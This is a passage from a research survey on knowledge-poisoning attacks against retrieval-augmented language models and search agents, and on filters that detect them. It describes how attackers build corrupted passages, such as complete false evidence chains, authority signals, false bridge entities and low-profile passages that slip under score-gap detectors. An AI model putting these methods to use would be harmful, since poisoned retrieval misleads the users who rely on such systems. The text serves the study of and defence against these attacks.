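Zhang and colleagues suggest enriching a knowledge base as a simple layer of defence. They had GPT-4o-mini write each added passage to support the correct answer to a known question, and they put the question at the start to improve retrieval. This is essentially PoisonedRAG's method with the correct answer in place of the false one, and it is very different from ordinary redundancy. To use it, an operator would need to know both the question and its correct answer beforehand.

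The expansion also changes the task for a multi-hop question, because a single added passage can support the final answer directly, so the model no longer has to combine the original gold passages. The results show that several passages with the complete true answer can outweigh one with a false answer, but not that a larger ordinary corpus would make the model more robust when the evidence is split across passages.

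### A complete answer in one passage

Even when the retriever finds the whole chain, the model has to infer that the actress in the first passage is the subject of the second. A corrupted passage can state that connection directly, so the model only has to accept one claim.

Su and colleagues provide indirect evidence that complete passages are easier to use. They gave models either the highest-scoring genuine passage or a generated passage that stated the correct answer. On HotpotQA, scores averaged 75 out of 100 with the genuine passage and 96 with the generated one. On Natural Questions, they averaged 80 and 97. The larger gap on HotpotQA would be expected if a single genuine passage often contains only part of the chain. But some genuine passages may have been irrelevant, so retrieval errors could account for some of the gap.

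Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, studied completeness more directly. They borrowed the idea of a chain of evidence from criminal law, where evidence must be relevant to the case and its parts must support one another. They required a text to contain what the question asks for, the question's important entities, and the relationships between those entities. From 2,000 questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they selected 1,336 whose supporting evidence met this definition.

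The false chains of evidence replaced the correct answer with another of the same type. Incomplete versions of these chains either left out important evidence or replaced a specific entity with a more general term. The rest of the text given to the model was irrelevant and contained no evidence for the correct answer. Complete false chains misled five models 85.4% of the time on average. Removing evidence lowered this by 20.6 percentage points, and making an entity less specific lowered it by 16.2.

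The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. On HotpotQA with no irrelevant text, removing part of the evidence chain cut the rate at which GPT-4 followed false evidence from 87% to 52%. For the weaker Llama-2-13B, the rate only fell from 78% to 77%.

Complete chains of true evidence were also more robust to contradiction. When Chang and colleagues mixed true evidence with contradictory statements, models answered correctly 84.1% of the time with complete chains. Accuracy was 21.4 points lower when evidence was missing and 15.3 points lower when an entity was less specific. As the proportion of misinformation rose from zero to 75%, accuracy fell by 18 points with complete chains and by about 24 with either incomplete version.

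In these experiments, models followed complete evidence more often than incomplete evidence. The incomplete versions left out information, so the results don't show whether models prefer one complete passage to the same facts split across two. A corrupted passage plausibly outweighs a chain of evidence because the model can use it without combining facts, but this explanation is still an inference.

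The same researchers then used completeness to strengthen attacks. Adding the features of a complete chain to PoisonedRAG passages raised average attack success on HotpotQA from 63% to 74%. They developed the idea further in *One Shot Dominance*, where each AuthChain passage has two parts. One part contains the false answer and all the entities and relationships in the question. The other attributes the answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date, to make the model less likely to rely on its own memory.

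The researchers tested each part separately. The table shows attack success averaged over six models and, in brackets, the share of questions for which the retriever returned the corrupted passage.

| Passage | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 59.5% (100%) | 56.2% (97%) | 44.8% (93%) |
| Chain only | 72.5% (99%) | 61.8% (93%) | 56.7% (89%) |
| Authority only | 77.3% (99%) | 55.2% (65%) | 58.0% (68%) |
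| Chain and authority | 87.0% (98%) | 77.8% (94%) | 81.5% (91%) |

Completeness does not appear to be the main reason for success on multi-hop questions. If it were, the chain should matter most on HotpotQA, but adding it to the authority signals raised success by about 10 points there and by 23 on each of the single-hop benchmarks. Authority alone also did better than the chain alone on HotpotQA for all six models.

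Much of the larger gain on Natural Questions probably came from retrieval. Adding the chain raised the share of corrupted passages that reached the model from 65% to 94%, while on HotpotQA almost all of them reached it without the chain. Success with authority alone was also higher on HotpotQA, which left less room for improvement.

The two parts weren't fully independent either. The program that wrote the authority text also received the question's entities and relationships, so the "authority only" passage may have contained some of the chain. The complete AuthChain passage joined two texts that each supported the false answer, and this repetition may have made it more persuasive. The combination worked better than either part, but the test can't isolate the effect of completeness.

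*One Shot Dominance* also applied the chain structure to true evidence. The researchers found 323 documents that supported correct answers to HotpotQA questions but didn't set out the full chain. They rewrote these documents as complete chains and mixed them with false documents written by GPT-4. When half of the documents were false, the rewriting raised average accuracy across three GPT models from 79.6% to 88.1%. When three quarters were false, accuracy rose from about 73% to 83%.

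GPT-3.5 benefited most. With equal numbers of true and false documents, its accuracy rose from 66% to 82%, while GPT-4o's rose from 87% to 92%. So completeness helped true documents as well as false ones. But the researchers knew which documents were true before they rewrote them. A system that rewrote every retrieved passage this way could also make a corrupted one more convincing.

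## False intermediate facts and retrieval in several steps

A corrupted passage can lead to a false answer in two ways. It can replace the whole chain by stating a complete false answer, as the self-contained passages in most attacks do. Or it can falsify a single link, so that the remaining steps lead to a false answer even though they use true passages.

### Changing the bridge entity

In the running example, suppose a corrupted passage lists Helen Gahagan Douglas, not Shirley Temple, as the actress who played Corliss Archer. Douglas was an actress who later served in the US House of Representatives, so a true passage about her would lead the model to answer "member of Congress". The attacker has written nothing false about any government position, and anyone checking that last step would find only genuine evidence.

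This route is also harder for the attacker because the model needs a second passage, about Douglas, which a system that searches once is unlikely to retrieve when the question doesn't name her. The target answer must also be something stated about the false bridge entity in a true passage, which limits the attacker's choice. Janet Waldo, who played Corliss Archer on radio, would be more believable than Douglas, but she held no government post. If the attacker used her, the model would probably give some other wrong answer or none, which lowers accuracy without raising the attack success rate.

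The attacker could instead falsify the last link by claiming that Temple held a post she never held. Any post could then be the target answer, but the claim would directly contradict the true passage about her.

Falsifying one link is easier in comparison questions. Suppose the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood have the same nationality. If a corrupted passage gives Derrickson a false nationality, comparing it with the true passage about Wood changes the answer from "yes" to "no". A single search can also find both passages.

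### One attacked hop among several

Let $a$ be the probability that a system gets an ordinary hop right, and $b$ the probability for a hop under attack. If the hops are independent and the final answer is correct only when every hop is, one falsified link in a question with $h$ hops leaves an accuracy of

$$b\,a^{h-1}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, the results are:

| Hops | No attack | One hop attacked | Every hop attacked |
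|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Accuracy falls as the chain grows, both with and without an attack. The ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy without one is always $b/a$, or about 0.56 here. The attack lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on a one-hop question and by slightly under 30 on a four-hop question. In this model, the extra errors on longer questions are ordinary mistakes at the hops that the attacker did not target.

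The last column multiplies the attacked value at every hop, which is wrong for a single falsified link. That calculation describes an attacker who supplies new false evidence for each hop, such as four corrupted passages for a four-hop question. The formula $1-(1-p)^h$ has the same problem if $p$ is the error rate under attack. Neither calculation fits a passage that replaces the whole chain.

Longer chains give the attacker more hops to choose from. Suppose a chain has four hops, each with an accuracy of 0.9 normally, and 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively under attack. Attacking a random hop leaves the whole chain with an average accuracy of 38%, while attacking the weakest leaves 22%. If ordinary accuracy also differs between hops, the attacker does the most damage at the hop with the lowest ratio of attacked to ordinary accuracy.

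Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, studied weak hops without an attacker. They gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, and moved the gold documents between the beginning, middle and end of the text. On 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions, Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both gold documents at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each place, it scored 21.5%, closer to the lower figure, a pattern they call the weakest link effect.

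Their numbers also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If position affected both hops equally and independently, accuracy with the documents split would be the square root of $0.297\times0.187$, or about 23.6%; the measured figure was two points lower. For Qwen2.5-14B, the same calculation gives 31.7%, compared with a measured 30.1%. Multiplication is therefore a reasonable approximation here, though it slightly overestimates accuracy.

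The same team also told models to rely on the wrong documents. This lowered accuracy on MuSiQue, where the second hop depends on the first, but had little effect on NeoQA, a benchmark of fictional news whose questions often use separate pieces of evidence. NeoQA is also multiple-choice, which may explain part of the difference. The misleading instructions had little effect on Qwen3-8B when it reasoned at length before answering. None of the documents contained planted falsehoods, so these results show which hops are fragile but not how often an attack on them would succeed.

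### Removal and split-knowledge tests

Dahal and Xiong tested which passages a successful attack needs. Under attack, Llama-3-8B's answers to 60 HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's target. When Dahal and Xiong reran those questions with only the corrupted passage, 57 answers still contained it. The target also remained in 60 of 64 answers on Natural Questions, and in 54 of 57 on HotpotQA with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

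They also removed the corrupted passage and kept the rest. After that, 45 of the 46 HotpotQA answers that had contained the target only under attack no longer contained it. These attacks therefore succeeded mainly by replacing the whole chain, as expected from PoisonedRAG's design.

Dahal and Xiong examined the other route in the split-knowledge test. For 311 HotpotQA questions, they wrote corrupted passages intended to produce the target answer only in combination with a genuine passage. They then removed the corrupted passage, the genuine one, or both, to find the cases that needed the combination. The table shows how many answers contained the target.

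| | Llama 8B, Contriever retriever | Llama 8B, BGE retriever | Llama 70B, Contriever retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Under attack | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Corrupted passage sufficed alone | 17 | 12 | 14 |
| Needed both passages | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Even with the most vulnerable combination, the attack produced the target answer in only 27 of 311 cases, and most of those didn't need the genuine passage. A model may repeat the only plausible answer it sees without checking that the evidence connects it to the question.

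Retrieval also limited the attack. Contriever returned both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions, so the 7 true combinations are about 5% of the cases where one was possible. The 8-billion-parameter model gave an exactly correct answer to only 53 questions without an attack, which suggests it was poor at combining true passages too. But the larger model answered 111 correctly and still produced no true combinations, so weak reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

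In this test, falsifying one link was much less effective than replacing the chain, but the test used only a single search. A system that searches again can look up the false bridge entity by name.

### Searching again after a false answer

Many systems alternate between retrieval and reasoning. In the running example, such a system might first find that Temple played Corliss Archer and then use her name to search for her government posts.

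The same process can also reinforce a false first answer. If the system accepts that Douglas played the part, it next searches for Douglas's government posts. The retriever returns true passages about her, although the attacker planted nothing about her career. It may never return the passage about Temple, because the new query no longer mentions the film or the role.

Small changes to a query can greatly change the search results. *RE-Searcher* (2025) reports that, in tests without an attacker, adding, deleting or replacing a single word often reduced the similarity between the old and new results to below 0.6. Replacing Temple's name with Douglas's changes the most important words in the query.

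A later search can correct the error if it rechecks the first link. A query about the cast of *Kiss and Tell* would probably find the true film passage. A query about Douglas's political career probably wouldn't, although a biography might mention that her only Hollywood film was *She* (1935). The model would still have to detect the conflict and discard its earlier answer.

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that searching in steps can correct early mistakes when there is no attacker. They tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops. Each model could search up to five times and wrote a partial answer before each new query. Accuracy averaged 81%, compared with 69% when the models received all the gold passages at once. Part of the gain came from extra reasoning. GPT-4o scored 56% with the gold passages,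 78% when it also had to reason step by step, and 82% with repeated searches.

The system sometimes kept searching for a similar but incorrect chemical term, or stopped before it had evidence for most of the hops. An attacker could exploit both failures. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with repeated search, but its overall accuracy rose by just 2.7 points because repeated search also made it fail on questions that it had answered correctly from the gold passages.

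The controller's memory could also matter under attack. At each step, the model received all ten new passages, at most two passages from each earlier step, and its previous partial answers. If it had accepted a false name, the passage contradicting that name might no longer be in its input.

### Sequential, branching and loop designs

Zhang and colleagues compared several RAG designs in their 2025 benchmark of poisoning attacks. A sequential design retrieves once and then answers. A branching design drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best. A conditional design first decides whether to search at all, and a loop design can search repeatedly. These are their results on Natural Questions:

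| System | Attack success, PoisonedRAG | Accuracy, PoisonedRAG | Attack success, CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 62% | 27% | 88% |
| AAR (sequential) | 66% | 23% | 89% |
| SuRe (branching) | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | 55% | 27% | 83% |
| IRCoT (loop) | 60% | 27% | 87% |
| RQRAG (loop) | 70% | 26% | 73% |
| FLARE (loop) | 11% | 65% | 12% |

IRCoT did almost no better than basic RAG. It searches again only if its first response doesn't contain an answer, so a corrupted passage that states a complete answer can stop the search after one round. RQRAG splits a question into smaller ones, which raised PoisonedRAG's success rate and lowered CorruptRAG's. Splitting helps little on these questions because most have only one hop.

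FLARE was much more robust because it often didn't retrieve anything. It first answers from memory and searches only if the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. It therefore also makes less use of good evidence. When the researchers added 30 true passages per question, accuracy under PoisonedRAG rose to 89% for basic RAG but only 77% for FLARE. On a multi-hop question about obscure people, the model would have to search more often and would lose some of this protection.

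These results provide little evidence about false intermediate facts, because the questions were mostly single-hop and the attacker planted several passages for each. The comparison does show that a loop gives little protection when the first search returns a complete false answer.

A separate test on conversations suggests that later queries can be harder to attack. Before searching, the system used the earlier dialogue to rewrite each user's question. With GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 44%, compared with 62% in the ordinary setting, and the retrieval score for corrupted passages was 0.65 instead of 0.96. The researchers attribute the drop to the rewritten questions matching the corrupted passages less closely. The dialogue may also have given the model useful evidence. In a multi-hop system, a passage written to match the original question could likewise lose its advantage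 once the system searches for Temple by name.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models can compare sources before they answer. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single document could still mislead them. The document presented a line of reasoning that led to the false answer. An attacking model used the target system's responses to revise the document up to three times. The retriever returned five documents in a single search, and the researchers checked every final answer by hand.

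| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen3 | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| GLM4.5 | 71% | 52% | 59% |

All three models were most vulnerable on HotpotQA. Retrieval doesn't fully explain the difference, because when the document reached GLM4.5, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on HotpotQA and 54% on Natural Questions. But each rate comes from only 100 questions and may include target answers that would have appeared without an attack. The gaps for the other two models are small enough that they could be due to chance.

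The revisions raised success rates substantially. Before them, the rates on HotpotQA were between 39% and 47%. An attacker who can't observe the system's responses would probably have lower success rates than those in the table.

The team also compared two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 58% of questions with the standard model and 51% with the reasoning version. For AdversarialCoT, the rates were 72% and 74%. Reasoning therefore gave at most a small advantage against false evidence in this comparison. The experiment did not test whether a reasoning model would recover through further searches, because the system retrieved documents only once.

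### Search agents

A search agent decides what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested such agents by placing one false article at the top of the first search results. They built a fictional web of 15,476 articles so that the models couldn't answer from memory. No single article contained the complete answer to a question, but several independent articles supported the true claims.

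The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds. Accuracy also fell sharply for o3, o1 and GPT-4o. The agents rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in wrong answers. The true evidence was available, so most of these failures came from how the agents searched and weighed what they found.

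Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a multi-step system facing one corrupted passage, but the researchers forced the article into first place, which a real attacker might not manage. They also did not measure accuracy separately for articles that replaced the whole answer and articles that falsified one link in the reasoning chain. The strongest model tested was GPT-5, and newer agents may check more sources.

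In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an agent accepts a false claim. They asked ten agents for product recommendations on a simulated web that included pages promoting invented brands. Agents that could search and open pages were less likely to recommend a fake brand than systems that received all the retrieved text at once. Telling the agents to be cautious made them verify claims more often, but verification rarely led them to withdraw a claim they had already accepted.

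The distinction between verification and recovery still applies to a false bridge entity, even though the attacker in that study had 770 false pages on the simulated web and the task was to recommend a product rather than answer a factual question. For example, an agent might look for a second source about Douglas, confirm that she served in Congress, and never check whether she appeared in the film.

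An agent can also reach the correct final answer despite an error in the middle of the chain. For example, it might accept Douglas as the actress and still answer "Chief of Protocol" from memory. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) therefore counts an answer as correct only if the agent's reasoning also avoided the false evidence, and it measures refusals separately. A language model judges the reasoning, so the result depends on that judge and on how fully the agent's written steps reflect how it reached its answer.

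### Graph-based retrieval

Some systems turn the corpus into a knowledge graph before they answer questions. Each fact becomes a link between two entities. For example, one fact links *Kiss and Tell* to Shirley Temple, and another links Temple to Chief of Protocol. The system can then follow the links instead of looking for passages that resemble the question.

Attackers can use both routes here too. The attack in *RAG Safety* (2025) adds a complete false path. For a two-hop question, it inserts one link from the question's main entity to a randomly chosen bridge entity and another from that entity to the target answer. This is the graph version of replacing the whole chain, but it takes two false facts instead of one.

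*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) presents an attack on the links in a chain. It finds relations that several questions share, adds text that creates a competing relation, and adds more text to support it. A false link from *Kiss and Tell* to Douglas could affect questions about the actress's birthplace, education and government posts, whereas an attacker who replaces whole chains would need a separate false answer for each question. Because the attack also uses supporting text, it doesn't show whether a single passage would be enough.

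## Filtering passages one at a time

An obvious defence against a corrupted passage is to remove it before the model reads it. A second program, the filter, scores each retrieved passage and drops the ones that fail. Some filters keep a passage only if it seems to support an answer. Others look for signs of an attack, such as several passages that are nearly alike or one that matches the question suspiciously well.

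Filters of the first kind count a passage as good only if it supports the answer by itself. Neither true passage in the running example does, so a corrupted passage that states a complete false answer may be the only one to meet this standard.

### Scoring each passage for support

Kumar built a filter around an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Rules first turn the question into a statement that leaves the answer open, so "Who directed *Inception*?" becomes "a person directed *Inception*". The model then estimates the probability that each passage implies this statement, and the filter drops passages with low probabilities.

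Kumar's measure of separation, the probability that a gold passage outscores a distractor, is called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Ties count as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{\text{gold}}>s_{\text{distractor}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{gold}}=s_{\text{distractor}}).$$

Suppose two gold passages score 0.6 and 0.2, and three distractors score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The gold passage scores higher in five of the six gold-distractor pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Changing the filter's cut-off doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't make up for scores that barely separate the two groups.

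| Benchmark | Embedding similarity | Entailment | Entailment, correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| HotpotQA | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.807 | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| MuSiQue | 0.762 | 0.560 | 0.632 |

On SQuAD, where each question is about a single Wikipedia paragraph, entailment worked almost as well as embedding similarity. It was much worse on the multi-hop benchmarks, and close to guessing on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even putting the correct answer into the statement helped little, so the statement's vague wording wasn't the main problem. The SQuAD result somewhat overstates how well single-hop filtering works, because a SQuAD gold passage always contains the answer, which a real search can't guarantee.

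Another test supports the explanation that single passages are insufficient. When Kumar joined both gold passages for a HotpotQA question into one text, AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.881. The average entailment probability was 0.103 for one gold passage and 0.560 for the pair. Extra length didn't cause the increase. In a related test, a gold passage joined to a distractor was longer than a gold pair but averaged only 0.127.

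Comparison questions fit the same explanation. For example, a passage about Scott Derrickson can't by itself establish whether he and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Embedding similarity easily finds both gold passages for comparison questions, but entailment AUC on HotpotQA's comparison questions was only 0.616 for gold passages that contain the answer and 0.513 for those that don't.

Kumar then tested how the filter affected answers by having a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer from the top five passages, with and without the filter. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to one in the answer key after minor clean-up.

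| Benchmark | Exact match, no filter | Exact match, filter | Gold passages kept, no filter | Gold passages kept, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0 | 33.6 | 92% | 46% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0 | 27.8 | 87% | 42% |
| MuSiQue (two-hop only) | 20.9 | 9.7 | 74% | 35% |

The filter lowered scores by 13.4, 6.2 and 11.2 points. It kept an average of 1.2 passages per question, which is usually too few for a two-passage chain. A looser cut-off would have helped little, since even the loosest one tested on HotpotQA rejected 84% of the gold passages that contained the answer.

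Scoring passages in pairs didn't solve the problem either. It reached an AUC of 0.811 on HotpotQA, but the top-scoring pair was the correct one only 44.4% of the time. Filtering this way didn't improve exact match on any of the three benchmarks, and it significantly lowered it on MuSiQue. Only an ideal selector given the gold passages in advance beat unfiltered retrieval.

This kind of filtering may hurt stronger models more because they could have used the evidence it removes. On HotpotQA, the filter trailed the best practical alternative by 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 19.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The trend was less regular on MuSiQue, where the gap shrank from 11.2 points with the second-largest model to 8.1 with the largest. These models are all very small by current standards, and the entailment models came from a single family.

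### Adding an attacker

None of Kumar's tests included a corrupted passage, but the scores suggest that filtering could favor one over the true passages. The entailment model measures whether a passage implies an answer, and a false passage can imply one as clearly as a true passage can. SQuAD gold passages, which each support an answer alone, had an average entailment probability of 0.693, compared with 0.103 for single gold passages on HotpotQA. A self-contained false passage also supports an answer alone. If corrupted passages of this kind score like SQuAD gold passages, many cut-offs would keep the false passage and drop the true ones.

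Such a filter could therefore make an attack more successful by removing the evidence against the false answer. Scoring passages in pairs might not help, because a pair containing a complete false answer also supports an answer.

Nobody appears to have measured how corrupted passages score in this set-up, or how much attack success would rise. The result would also depend on the attack. For example, a passage that only names Douglas as the actress is no more sufficient to answer the question alone than the true film passage, so the filter might drop both.

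### Scoring against a sub-question

Kumar proposes fixing this by scoring each passage against the step it is supposed to support. In the running example, the filter would score passages for the second hop against "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?", which the Temple passage answers on its own.

MuSiQue includes the sub-questions behind each of its multi-hop questions, so Kumar could test the idea directly. The table gives the AUC for identifying the passage that supports a later hop when the statement came from the original question, from a sub-question written by an off-the-shelf model, or from MuSiQue's own sub-question.

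| Source of the statement | All questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.546 | 0.570 | 0.503 | 0.558 |
| Sub-question by Qwen2.5-7B | 0.637 | 0.710 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| MuSiQue's sub-question | 0.840 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.804 |

With the right sub-question, the same entailment model worked well even on four-hop questions. The off-the-shelf model achieved about a third of that gain overall and clearly improved results only on two-hop questions. It wrote only one follow-up question, which isn't enough when two or three hops remain. Writing one sub-question after each hop might work better, but Kumar didn't test this. Kumar also didn't measure whether better scores led to better answers.

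An attack could undermine the repair at the first hop. MuSiQue's sub-questions already contain the correct answers to earlier hops, whereas a real system has to find them. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own sub-questions after reading the top retrieved passage, AUC was 0.661 if that passage was gold but 0.546 if it wasn't, the same as with the original question. When the model wrote them without any passage, AUC was 0.533.

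Corrupted passages often rank first, so the system may well write its next sub-question from a passage the attacker controls. If that passage names Douglas, the sub-question will be about her government posts. Even a filter that works perfectly could then keep a true passage about the wrong woman.

Scoring passages against sub-questions removes a bias against the true evidence, but it doesn't show which of two conflicting passages is true, even when the sub-question is correct. A false claim about Temple's post supports an answer to the second sub-question as well as the genuine passage does, so the system needs another way to choose between them.

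### Looking for similar passages

When attackers plant several passages to support one false answer, the passages tend to resemble each other. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, use this similarity in RAGDefender, a filter that needs no extra calls to a language model. It first estimates how many retrieved passages are corrupted, then decides which to remove.

For single-hop questions, the estimate comes from dividing the passages into two clusters and checking how many share the same prominent words. For multi-hop questions, RAGDefender calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. With $k$ passages, the mean for passage $i$ is

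$$s_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j).$$

The estimate $N$ is the number of passages whose mean is above the average of all the means and whose median is above the median of all the medians. The filter then takes the $N(N-1)/2$ most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if this formula gives zero, and removes the $N$ passages that feature most strongly in them.

A single corrupted passage has no near-duplicate that would help the filter detect it. In the running example, the most similar pair might well be the passages about *Kiss and Tell* and its sequel, which share a character and a star, so the filter could remove part of the true chain. Because the filter compares passages only with one another, it can also flag some when none are corrupted.

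Kim and colleagues report their most striking result for a much heavier attack. With four corrupted passages for every genuine one on Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut attack success against Google's Gemini model from 89% to 2%. Dekel and colleagues tested the same filter against one to three corrupted passages, using the in-set version of the attack. These are their HotpotQA results for Llama-8B:

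| Corrupted passages | *k* | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RAGDefender | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 68% | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 66% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| 2 | 5 | 77% | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| 2 | 10 | 77% | 28% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 10 | 82% | 38% | 7% | 21% |

With five retrieved passages, the filter failed against one corrupted passage and lowered accuracy, presumably because it removed genuine evidence. It worked much better against two corrupted passages, so an attacker would succeed more than twice as often by planting one instead of two.

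The result for one corrupted passage among ten is harder to explain, because that passage still has no twin. One possible reason is that the multi-hop rule can remove more passages when *k* is larger. At most half the passages can be above the median, so the rule can remove up to two out of five but up to five out of ten. A corrupted passage written to match the whole question may also partly resemble many of the genuine passages, which would raise its average similarity.

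Removing more passages would also risk removing part of the true chain. That fits the results, in which accuracy rose by only one point while attack success fell by 41. On TriviaQA, where several passages may state the same answer, the filter raised accuracy from 57% to 68% at the same *k*. But accuracy on Natural Questions stayed at 35%, so the number of hops can't be the whole explanation.

The pattern was similar in the in-corpus version. Attack success on HotpotQA stayed at 67% with *k* = 5 and fell from 61% to 30% with *k* = 10.

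### Looking for a suspiciously good match

A lone corrupted passage may still stand out by matching the question better than any other passage. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use only the retriever's scores, including one that measures the gap between scores and another that measures their spread. They set each detector's cut-off to flag about 1% of clean searches, and the system refused to answer whenever a detector flagged the retrieved set.

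The table shows how many of the answers containing the attacker's target each detector blocked, with Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages.

| Benchmark | Corrupted passages per question | Score gap | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

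This is almost the opposite of RAGDefender's results. The score detectors worked best against one corrupted passage and barely worked against five. Five corrupted passages filled every place in the HotpotQA results, leaving no lower-scoring genuine passages to contrast with them.

The difference between the benchmarks probably arises because genuine passages on HotpotQA are often only partial matches, so a full match stands out, while on Natural Questions a genuine passage can match nearly as well. The gap detector's cut-offs fit this explanation. The detector required a gap of 0.43 on HotpotQA but only 0.257 on Natural Questions, and half of the successful attacks on Natural Questions still fell below that.

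In the main experiment, the retriever processed up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each corrupted passage but only 128 of each genuine one, which could have made detection too easy. With the same limit for both, the gap detector still blocked 65 of 66 answers on HotpotQA. It also blocked 61 of 63 when the researchers removed differences in embedding size. The contrast between benchmarks persisted with Mistral-7B, where the gap detector blocked 78 of 80 answers on HotpotQA and 38 of 72 on Natural Questions.

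These figures overstate the benefit to the user, who receives no answer when the detector works. Some of the blocked answers would have contained the target even without an attack.

A less conspicuous passage could probably escape detection. Suppose the detector measures the gap between the two highest scores, the best genuine passage scores 1.0, and the cut-off is 0.43. A corrupted passage that scores 1.6 would trigger the detector, but one that scores 1.2 would rank first undetected. PoisonedRAG passages include the question itself, which may raise their scores far more than necessary. The reduced version of AuthChain, which skips the step of covering every part of the question, still reached the model for almost every HotpotQA question, so an attacker may have plenty of room to make a passage less obvious.

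Dahal and Xiong's split-knowledge test, whose passages didn't contain the whole false chain, offers some evidence for this. The gap detector blocked 10 of the 27 answers that contained the target, and the spread detector blocked 8. With the BGE retriever, neither blocked any of the 18 such answers. But the researchers hadn't designed these passages to evade detection. A passage that states a complete false answer but has a retrieval score only slightly above the others remains untested.

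Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use word counts to filter out passages with an unusually high concentration of words related to the question and its answer. Their simpler filter, FilterRAG, uses one cut-off and sometimes removes genuine passages that match the question closely. A second version combines several statistics to reduce such errors. Multi-hop evidence may be safer from this filter than from an entailment filter, because a passage like the one about Temple shares few words with the question, though the film passage is at greater risk.

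### Removing a passage to see whether the answer changes

If one passage determines the answer, removing it should change the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, built a filter on this principle. The model first answers using all the passages and then answers again with each one left out. For passage $i$, the filter calculates

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+\lambda\,\max(0,\Delta H_i),$$

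where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The filter removes the passage with the highest score and the model answers a final time. For five passages, scoring takes six answers instead of one.

This approach suits an attack by a single self-contained passage, because removing that passage nearly always eliminated the target answer in Dahal and Xiong's tests. Even on a multi-hop question, removing the corrupted passage should then cause a large change, while removing a true passage should cause a small one.

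When an attack has failed or there isn't one, the filter may delete a passage the model needs. If the model has correctly combined the film passage and the Temple passage, removing either could change its answer. On a single-hop question with three passages stating the same fact, removing one would change little. RAGuard acknowledges that the signals weaken on multi-hop questions and that the filter can flag a genuine passage containing a unique fact.

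The team tested the full defence only on Natural Questions, where it reduced attack success to zero. But the attacks were already weak. In one condition, 69 questions had a corrupted passage among the retrieved candidates, and without the defence, the attack succeeded on only about seven of them.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, compared RAGuard with three methods that filter or rerank passages on HotpotQA, but with five corrupted passages per question. GRADA uses a graph of the passages, GMTP looks for words that seem improbable in their context, and ProGRank penalises passages whose match to the question becomes unstable after small random changes. The attack columns are for PoisonedRAG. F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with the correct answer, was measured without an attack.

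| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | F1 without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 1% | 0.440 |
| RAGuard | 35% | 33% | 0.431 |
| GRADA | 8% | 23% | 0.251 |
| GMTP | 9% | 10% | 0.300 |
| ProGRank | 3% | 30% | 0.304 |

RAGuard hardly reduced F1, a smaller loss than expected from the argument about broken chains. It also had the highest accuracy under attack, although it blocked fewer attacks than the others. The lower blocking rate is unsurprising, because removing one passage may change nothing when several support the same false answer.

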